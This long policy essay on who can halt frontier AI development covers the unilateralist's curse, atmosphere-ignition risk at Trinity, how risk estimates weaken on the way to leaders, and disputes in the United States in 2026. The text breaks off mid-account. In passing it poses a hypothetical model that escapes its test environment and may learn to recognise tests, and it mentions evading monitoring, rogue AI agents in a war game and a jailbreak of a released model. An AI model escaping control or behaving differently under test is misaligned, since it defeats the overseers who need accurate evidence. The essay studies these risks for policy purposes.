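All of these rules assume that a halt binds everyone. If several developers can train frontier models and nobody can stop them all, development continues until the most permissive developer stops. Suppose five developers independently judge where the danger becomes too great, and their thresholds scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of five such thresholds is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the most permissive developer would stop near 72. With ten developers, the last would stop near 75.

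Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. In their model, N agents each want to take an action only if its true value, V, is positive. Each agent sees V plus a random error, and F gives the probability that an error falls below a given size. If V is negative, the probability that at least one agent acts anyway is

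1 − F(−V)^N.

If an action's true value is −1 and each agent's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four agents, the mistake happens about half the time, and with five, it happens 58% of the time. The agents care only about the common good and underestimate as often as they overestimate, but the group still acts too often because the most optimistic estimate determines whether it acts.

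AI companies also have commercial reasons to continue, which raise their thresholds further. But in the model, removing the profit motive wouldn't be enough to stop them from going too far.

Assuming independence probably exaggerates the effect, because developers read the same research and hire one another's staff. If half the variance in their thresholds came from influences they all share, the most permissive of the five thresholds would average 68 instead of 72. But a shared mistake would then shift all five, and comparing them would not reveal it.

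The bias reverses when any member of a group can block an action, as Bostrom and colleagues illustrate with the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. If each of the five developers could halt everyone's work, development would stop at the lowest of their five thresholds, which averages about 48. If 60 is the right place to stop, giving every developer a veto misses it by as much as leaving every developer free to proceed.

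The two errors may not be equally harmful, however. A state can restart a project it halted too early, but it may not recover from a loss of control. That is a good argument for giving a safety team a veto, although the argument is weaker if a rival would use the delay to win.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The simplest way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But that can take too long, the information is sometimes dangerous to share, and people often still disagree afterwards.

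An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to act matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, so it should ask what the action is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest. In one version of the model, both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If there are two agents, each should act only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and if there are four, only when it exceeds 1. The agent has to guess how many others there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation.

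Their other remedy is to change who decides, without changing anyone's beliefs. Letting one member decide, even one chosen by height, would remove the bias towards action, because that person's errors are as likely to be cautious as rash. A majority vote does better because extreme estimates have little effect on the median. For the five developers, a binding vote would lower the average stopping point from 72 to 60.

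A majority vote restrains only those who accept it. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) describes a March 1939 meeting where the physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed whether to publish work on the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two did not, and he accepted the majority's view. Szilard had also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France not to publish, but the team published in *Nature* that March and April, and on 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

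American AI developers could agree on a limit among themselves and still face the same problem abroad. Bostrom and colleagues observe that deferring to national law can recreate the unilateralist's curse between nations, because the nation with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to permit it.

They also note that limiting the vote to those able to act excludes people who thought the action unwise and so never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who judged the technology too dangerous to build.

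Some people who defied their colleagues were right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American decisions in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. They admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

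This reply doesn't settle the matter for ordinary science. But the historical record is a poor guide to loss of control, because if one actor, acting alone, caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the view that the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can avoid it, so the practical question is whether AI developers adjust for it. Their published policies suggest they don't. OpenAI's has a clause on matching a less careful competitor, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes a similar one in Anthropic's. The remedy for the curse requires each developer to become more cautious, but under these clauses the least cautious developer can make the others less cautious.

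### Where the power to stop comes from

An order to halt AI development works only if the person giving it controls something that development needs. An organisation chart shows who may give the order, but the analyst should also find out what each actor controls, how quickly the actor can withhold it and who can overrule the decision.

A statute is the clearest source of such power, since a regulator can enforce it in court, but legislatures usually act slowly. Emergency powers are faster. Under the US Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the act to monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training. That would in effect ban private training runs without nationalising any company, although it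 is contested whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

Those who control chips and electricity can stop a training run even where no law applies, by cutting power to the datacentre or withdrawing the machines. The owners of the machines also see much of what their customers do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that Amazon Web Services told US officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before the government temporarily restricted access to it in June 2026. The essay describes cloud companies, AI developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision, and predicts that cloud companies will become something like regulators.

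Contracts give a supplier the narrower power to restrict how a state uses its models. Anthropic let the government use its models in classified work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly challenged those limits. A developer that refuses to drop such limits can keep its own model out of a weapon, but it can't stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model or that company from training a better one.

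Staff can refuse to work. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse tasks that they reasonably fear will kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a right covers only the worker's own duties and doesn't let them halt a whole project. A refusal stops development only if enough skilled people join it and their employer can't replace them. Refusals will have less effect as AI systems do more of the work.

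The power to order an action does not always include the power to prevent it. Ellsberg, who once worked on American nuclear war plans, told 80,000 Hours that the codes carried with the US president only identify who is giving a launch order, and do not let the president physically stop a launch by officers who hold the necessary combinations. If he is right, even the clearest case of a single decider is less clear when the president decides not to launch.

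### Two effective thresholds in one state

Halting an AI project at home and sabotaging one abroad involve different people. Company boards, regulators, courts and legislators may all have a part in a domestic halt, while the head of government, the intelligence services and the armed forces handle sabotage. In the United States, covert action requires a written finding by the president, and no AI company or safety agency has a formal say. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for later offensive operations. This work didn't depend on any decision to slow American AI.

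In the example of the five actors, the safety team might have a veto over development at home while the president alone decides on sabotage. The state would then stop its own project at 40 and leave a rival's alone until 90, even if every actor applied the same threshold to both decisions. A rival that took the domestic halt as a sign of imminent sabotage would be wrong by 50 points. It could easily make this mistake, since it may not know the rule for either decision.

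The actors may also have different thresholds for halting the domestic project and sabotaging a rival's. Fear of losing the race might lead a president to let the domestic project continue until it reached 90 and to order sabotage when the rival's reached 50. The state would then attack a project less advanced than one it was willing to build. Fear of retaliation would raise the threshold for sabotage, perhaps above the domestic one.

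Of the two theories of deterrence, MAIM depends on each state's threshold for sabotage, while shared-fear deterrence depends more on the state's domestic threshold. An analyst should record both thresholds for every state, along with the decision rule behind each.

### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how far the people who actually decide can differ from those with formal authority. In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer. Edward Teller pointed out that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the reaction released enough energy to sustain itself, it could spread around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

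Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, said in a 1991 interview that he then worked through the nitrogen reaction and found it "incredibly unlikely". The interview appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer after returning from his meeting with Compton.

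Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that Compton and Oppenheimer feared Germany would build a bomb first, so they chose to press ahead while the physicists were still working out the risk, which made continuing the default.

Teller later had Emil Konopinski make more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. The 1946 report summarising the work, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that burning air would lose more energy through radiation than fusion supplied at any temperature, so the reaction would die out. The report still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, three in tests and two over Japan.

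The limit of three in a million that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to Compton comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Bethe rejected the story. He wrote that ignition was impossible, so there had never been any such probability, and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe thought Compton had kept worrying because he never saw the calculations. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, one-ninth of Buck's figure. An analyst should therefore record Buck's figure as his account of Compton's tolerance, given 17 years after the conversation with Oppenheimer.

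Accounts of the physicists' estimates conflict too. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Ellsberg told 80,000 Hours that Fermi put the chance at 10% because the theorists might have overlooked something. Bethe remembered the bets as a joke to relieve the tension and said Fermi didn't believe ignition was possible.

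The theorists were right about the atmosphere, but Ord doubts they had checked their work well enough. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe. Ord compares their calculation with the one for Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. That bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because a form of lithium its designers had thought inert added to the blast. If there had been a 1% chance of a comparable mistake about ignition, the total risk could have been below three in a million only if the chance of disaster given a mistake was below three in 10,000. The calculation couldn't provide that figure, because the figure concerns what happens if the calculation is wrong. Ord suggests that a second team working separately, and another assigned to argue against proceeding, would have helped.

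Very little of this seems to have reached the politicians. Ellsberg found no evidence that anyone at a high level in Washington, including President Truman, heard of any chance of ignition before the test. Members of the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee heard about it only after the war, when, according to Time, Bethe told them that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

Hitler apparently knew more about a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a fission reaction could run out of control, and that this possibility displeased Hitler. His displeasure probably didn't decide whether Germany pursued the bomb, since Inside Science attributes the country's retreat from it largely to logistical problems.

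Truman had the authority to stop the Trinity test, but in practice the project's scientists decided whether the risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable, because they had the only estimates. Compton's limit on that risk, if he set one, dated from a time when stopping might have meant a German victory. Germany surrendered two months before the test. Stopping would then have done much less harm, so a president might reasonably have tolerated less risk, but there is no sign that anyone asked Truman to reconsider.

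## Checking how estimates change on the way to the leader

Truman apparently heard nothing about the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. More often, an estimate reaches the leader, but late or weakened. This raises the effective threshold for action, even if everyone who passes the estimate along is honest.

Suppose a leader decides alone and tolerates a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the risk rises by one percentage point for every 10 points of capability, the leader should stop at 50 points. But the estimate may pass through three offices that each trim it by a fifth, perhaps because each has some faith in its own safeguards. The leader then hears about half the original figure (0.8³ = 0.51) and doesn't stop until 98. Delay has a smaller effect. If capability grows by two points a month, a report that takes three months to arrive moves the stopping point from 50 to 56.

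### From the test to the briefing

Suppose a developer's safety team finds that a new model copied itself out of its test environment in 4 of 200 runs. The team knows which instructions led to the escapes, which safeguards were on and how many other runs came close. Managers are more likely to hear "2%, now fixed". The model may have stopped trying to escape, or it may only have learned to recognise the test, and managers can't tell which from that summary. They may also wait for more certainty before they act. In August 2026 OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An outside analyst can check for delay by comparing the dates of an incident and its disclosure, and for understatement by comparing the company's account with those of outside evaluators and former staff.

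Government testers then examine whatever version of the model the company supplies, for as long as the company allows. If they run a test 50 times and the true escape rate is 2%, they have a 36% chance of seeing no escapes, and reporting "We observed no escapes" would be accurate but misleading. The analyst should therefore look for the number of runs, the model version and the state of the safeguards. The analyst should also check who receives the findings first, since CAISI's reporting line has changed.

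Intelligence analysts combine such findings with secret reporting on foreign projects, and the agencies classify the result. Classification protects their sources, but it also keeps the estimate from many of the people best able to spot a mistake, often including the engineers who ran the test. Vague wording also obscures what an estimate means. In 1951 American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A sentence such as "the model may be able to evade monitoring" is open to an equally wide range of readings. Outsiders can detect softening when a caveat or dissent disappears between published editions.

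Last, an adviser summarizes all this for the president in a page or a few minutes, usually alongside the reasons for carrying on. The summary can easily leave out disagreement, so the president may hear that government testers saw no escapes without hearing that the company's own team saw four. The president's later public statements can help show which estimates mattered. A president who quotes a company head but never an agency's figures has probably not relied much on the agencies.

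### Leaders and intelligence agencies use different evidence

Even an estimate that arrives intact may not persuade the leader. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials.

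She tested three explanations. If observers judge by capabilities, their view of a rival should change as its arsenal grows or shrinks. If they judge by costly behaviour, it should change when the rival does something expensive or hard to reverse, such as invading a country. Her own explanation, "selective attention", predicts that leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, especially from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are best at measuring, mostly weapons. For each case, she checked whether opinions changed when an explanation predicted they would, and whether people cited the evidence it predicted.

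Under President Carter, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski saw Soviet intervention in Africa as part of a grand design. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw only opportunism, and still did after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion changed Carter's mind, partly because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June. None of the three cited the Soviet military build-up to explain his view. The intelligence agencies disagreed with one another about Soviet intentions, but they all based their arguments on Soviet military strength.

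President Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summits. Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and domestic reform strengthened that trust. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions and didn't change his mind. In 1930s Britain, Neville Chamberlain and other ministers relied on their personal impressions of Hitler while the Chiefs of Staff counted German armaments. In April 1938 the Chiefs estimated that Germany wouldn't be ready for war before January 1942.

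Analysts can also become less willing to disagree with a leader who has met his foreign counterpart. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled that when he briefed the president he had to remember that Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner hadn't.

Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that her explanation can't predict when a given leader will change their mind, and an event is easy to call vivid once it has changed someone's mind. The invasion of Afghanistan was both vivid and costly, so Carter's case can't separate their effects. Her finding about the agencies may partly reflect her choice of documents, since one of the main series of estimates she used was about Soviet strategic forces and was bound to discuss weapons. She concedes that she can't draw a firm conclusion about Britain's Chiefs of Staff, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence. She studied only observers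 who worked for Western democracies, and she doesn't try to establish who was right.

Her result applies most directly to an American president judging whether Beijing fears losing control of AI, because that judgment is about a rival's intentions. A conversation with Xi Jinping could easily sway the president more than a report that counts Chinese chips. It is a reasonable guess that leaders judge the danger of AI itself in the same way. The analyst should log the leader's meetings with company heads and any demonstrations the leader has seen, as well as the written reports.

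### When leaders bend the estimates

In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview about his book *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Rovner, another political scientist, says leaders press intelligence agencies to change their estimates when they have publicly committed to a policy and face serious opposition at home. Intelligence agencies carry authority, so a leader in that position needs to keep them from disagreeing in public. A leader who has made no public commitment can ignore the report instead.

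In 1964 President Johnson ignored a CIA paper that doubted the domino theory, the belief that a communist victory in Vietnam would cause neighbouring countries to fall to communism. By 1967 he had publicly claimed progress in an unpopular war, and officials pressed the CIA to accept the military's lower count of enemy forces. In 1969, when the Nixon administration was trying to get a missile defence system through Congress, the CIA's director deleted a passage that contradicted the defence secretary's account of Soviet aims. Rovner also covers President Ford's treatment of the Soviet estimates and the American and British cases for war in Iraq.

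Iraq is the most disputed case. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that political pressure had not changed the agencies' judgements about Iraqi weapons, although it found that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged scepticism. Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, thought they would have made much the same mistake without any pressure. Rovner can answer that analysts who know what the president wants don't need to be ordered to change their judgements. That's plausible, but it's also very hard to disprove, because such pressure leaves no trace. His theory is most useful for judging when to suspect pressure. Hegseth's strategy and Trump's denial of any concern about extinction are public commitments. If AI becomes a contested issue at home, intelligence reports that lower their estimates of the danger after those commitments deserve more suspicion than earlier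 reports.

### The missile gap

Agencies can distort an estimate without the leader's involvement. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, American analysts had to forecast how many intercontinental missiles it would deploy, with very little evidence. In the agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate of August 1960, the Air Force forecast 200 missiles for mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. In September 1961, with photographs from the new Corona satellites, the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

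The order of the forecasts matches each service's budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest forecast, and the Army and Navy, which stood to lose money to it, gave the lowest. But self-interest doesn't explain all of the error, because even the Army and Navy's forecast was too high by a factor of about 12. All of the forecasters filled a gap in the evidence by guessing what Soviet factories could produce, and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts encouraged high guesses.

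Secrecy then kept the best evidence out of the political argument. U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large deployment, but President Eisenhower wouldn't reveal what they had photographed, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap. When Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, the White House disowned the remark. A foreign government that judged American fears by the campaign would have been relying on an estimate Eisenhower already doubted.

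### Two presidents and Iran

In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it hadn't restarted the programme by mid-2007. In a footnote that many people who saw the headline didn't read, the agencies defined "programme" as weapon design and secret enrichment work. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment of uranium, which was expanding and could supply the material for a bomb.

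President George W. Bush released the main judgements of the estimate on Iran because he expected them to leak. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, he wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side", since he couldn't explain bombing Iran when his own agencies believed its weapons programme had stopped. His view of the danger seems to have changed much less than his ability to justify an attack. He may overstate the effect, because he was already fighting two wars and his defence secretary opposed a third. The estimate also constrained only the open use of force. According to later press reports, his administration was preparing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges at about the same time. A published estimate may therefore make it harder for a leader to justify missile strikes on a rival's datacentres without preventing covert sabotage.

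In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. Four days later a reporter reminded Trump of the testimony, and he replied, "I don't care what she said." On 20 June he said she was wrong. Gabbard then said that the media had taken her words out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months. American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites the next night.

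Gabbard's two statements are compatible, because a country can be weeks from a bomb without having decided to build one. Trump may have applied a different threshold to the same facts, attacking because Iran could build a bomb even though the agencies reported that it had not decided to. Bush would have had to win support for a war, whereas Trump ordered a single night of strikes in a war that Israel had already begun. Anyone who used the March testimony to predict American action would have been wrong within three months. Gabbard's change of emphasis also illustrates why an official's statements after the leader has spoken are weak evidence of what the agency believes.

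### Rehearsing a loss of control

No government has had to handle a catastrophic loss of control of AI, so exercises are the nearest evidence of what would reach leaders during one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in the "Day After" series at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

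In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. The fourth group was the only one made up entirely of officials, and the third had only one.

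The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to mobilise to forestall a move against Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI had escaped, and they couldn't do both. Some steps, such as isolating suspect datacentres, made sense in either case. Players in every run wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also noted that most AI expertise was in private companies and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the AI was doing.

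Smith and colleagues pool the views of officials and analysts, so readers can't tell from their results whether the two groups judged the danger differently. No participant played the president. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of RAND exercises with 119 participants, but those dealt with biological misuse.

The design also skips the hardest step, which is establishing who is responsible. In the second half, the players receive a confirmed finding that AI agents are responsible, but in a real crisis that finding would probably arrive late and be disputed. Agencies that have far more experience tracking China than rogue software might blame China first. A more demanding version would give the evidence to one player, acting as the head of an AI company, and record how long the evidence took to reach the others.

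### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent finding went most of the way from researchers to the leader. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

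The public had learned of the findings in pieces. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA issued a separate notice urging operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics. That notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

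Markets and even security experts struggled to make sense of this. Bitcoin fell sharply over the following days, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food. The NSA signed both announcements, so the difference between them probably reflects their audiences rather than a disagreement between agencies. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A flaw that nobody can exploit widely today is therefore serious for a military secret that must last 20 years, but much less urgent for an ordinary bank customer.

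Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed their methods, the affected algorithms, the exact dates of discovery, or which office received the first report. Without the dates, outsiders can't check the companies' assurance that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The findings do have some outside confirmation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief called the discovery new and valid.

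The warning also came with reasons to keep developing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to America's "commercial leadership" and national security.

This was an unusually easy finding to pass upward. Two companies had reached it independently, and government mathematicians could check it without relying on either company's judgement. The remedy was to replace old encryption, and doing so slows nobody's AI development. Evidence that a model might escape control would probably be statistical and open to dispute, and the remedy might be to stop training the model, at great cost to the company that reported the evidence.

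## Applying the method to the United States in 2026

The companies and the government found little to argue about in the cryptography findings of December. Earlier in 2026 they argued often, and mostly in public, over who could declare an AI model, or a way of using it, too dangerous. For each dispute, an analyst should record who judged what too dangerous, who prevailed, and what power they used. Anthropic was a party to most of these disputes, so the analyst also has to ask whether officials were acting on their view of AI or their view of Anthropic.

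### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

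Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a separate reason for each restriction: current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Neither objection fits the usual idea of a danger threshold, which assumes that danger grows with capability. A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, and the case against surveillance depends on the law as well as the model. Nobody in this dispute proposed to stop developing AI.

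Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage a national security system, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

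Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

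Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but its actual power was much smaller. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had wanted officials to phone for permission whenever they needed an exception. Even that arrangement would have covered only the two uses Anthropic prohibited, and only for its own model.

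The designation is poor evidence of how dangerous the Pentagon thought Claude was. Its only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 4 March, after the formal designation had been signed, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". The episode is much better evidence of the decision rule the Pentagon wanted, under which the law and commanders set the limits on military AI and suppliers have no say.

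On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the statute. She left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. Michael replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different law, and Anthropic had challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington.

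The appeals court upheld the parallel designation two to one on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as not covering a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November.

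Both rulings were in force at once, and together they divide the power fairly clearly. Anthropic can set terms for its own model, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy on those terms. The Pentagon can also keep Anthropic out of sensitive military systems, unless the full court decides otherwise, but under Lin's ruling it can't order its contractors to boycott the company altogether. An analyst should record that the Pentagon prevailed on its own purchases and that no one's power to stop AI development changed.

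### Mythos and the contest over testing

Anthropic alone made the year's first large decision about a dangerous model. On 7 April it announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The company was alarmed because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

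The danger here was misuse. Anthropic expected others to have equally capable models soon, and it wanted defenders to repair their software first. It therefore gave access to Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials, but the decision to withhold Mythos was its own and rested only on its control of the model.

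Anthropic did not stop development. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Fable was Anthropic's most capable release so far, but the company had become more confident in its safeguards over the previous two months. Its April decision, like OpenAI's Critical rating, was therefore a demand for more protection.

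Mythos also set off a contest inside the government over who should test such models. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The announcement disappeared from CAISI's website a few days later. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

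The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* identifies three factions. Commerce Department officials wanted civilian testing by agreement with the companies. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate the most capable models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Other aides, close to the industry, opposed regulation because it might slow the country down.

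Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that foreign governments would see the testing as a weapon. People on their side also told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. The argument for using the intelligence agencies is that a model able to break into most of the world's computers is already a national security matter.

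Whoever runs the tests will also influence which dangers the president hears about. Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies rely on what they are best at measuring, and for the NSA that is breaking into and defending computer networks. The NSA would probably be good at evaluating what a hostile government could do with a stolen or tricked model, but it might find out less about whether the model would resist its own developers. CAISI's technical links to the companies suit it better to that question, although its small staff can't examine every model in depth.

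On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute. The draft would have set up evaluations before release, given CAISI a formal mandate and required reports from companies building the most powerful systems. Industry allies inside the administration had lobbied against it, and Trump said he worried it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". This was a judgement about risk tolerance, because Trump didn't dispute that Mythos could break into computer systems but thought the testing rules might do more harm than good.

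Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed an order after all. It created a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The security officials had established the principle that the government should examine models early, but the industry's allies had kept it from becoming mandatory. In August, the companies were still unsure which models the order covered. Gold also heard suggestions of moving CAISI to another department or into the White House, so the dispute over testing had continued after the order.

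### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government used compulsion ten days into the voluntary framework. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about Fable 5. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared a report on a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to The Decoder, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting at the White House.

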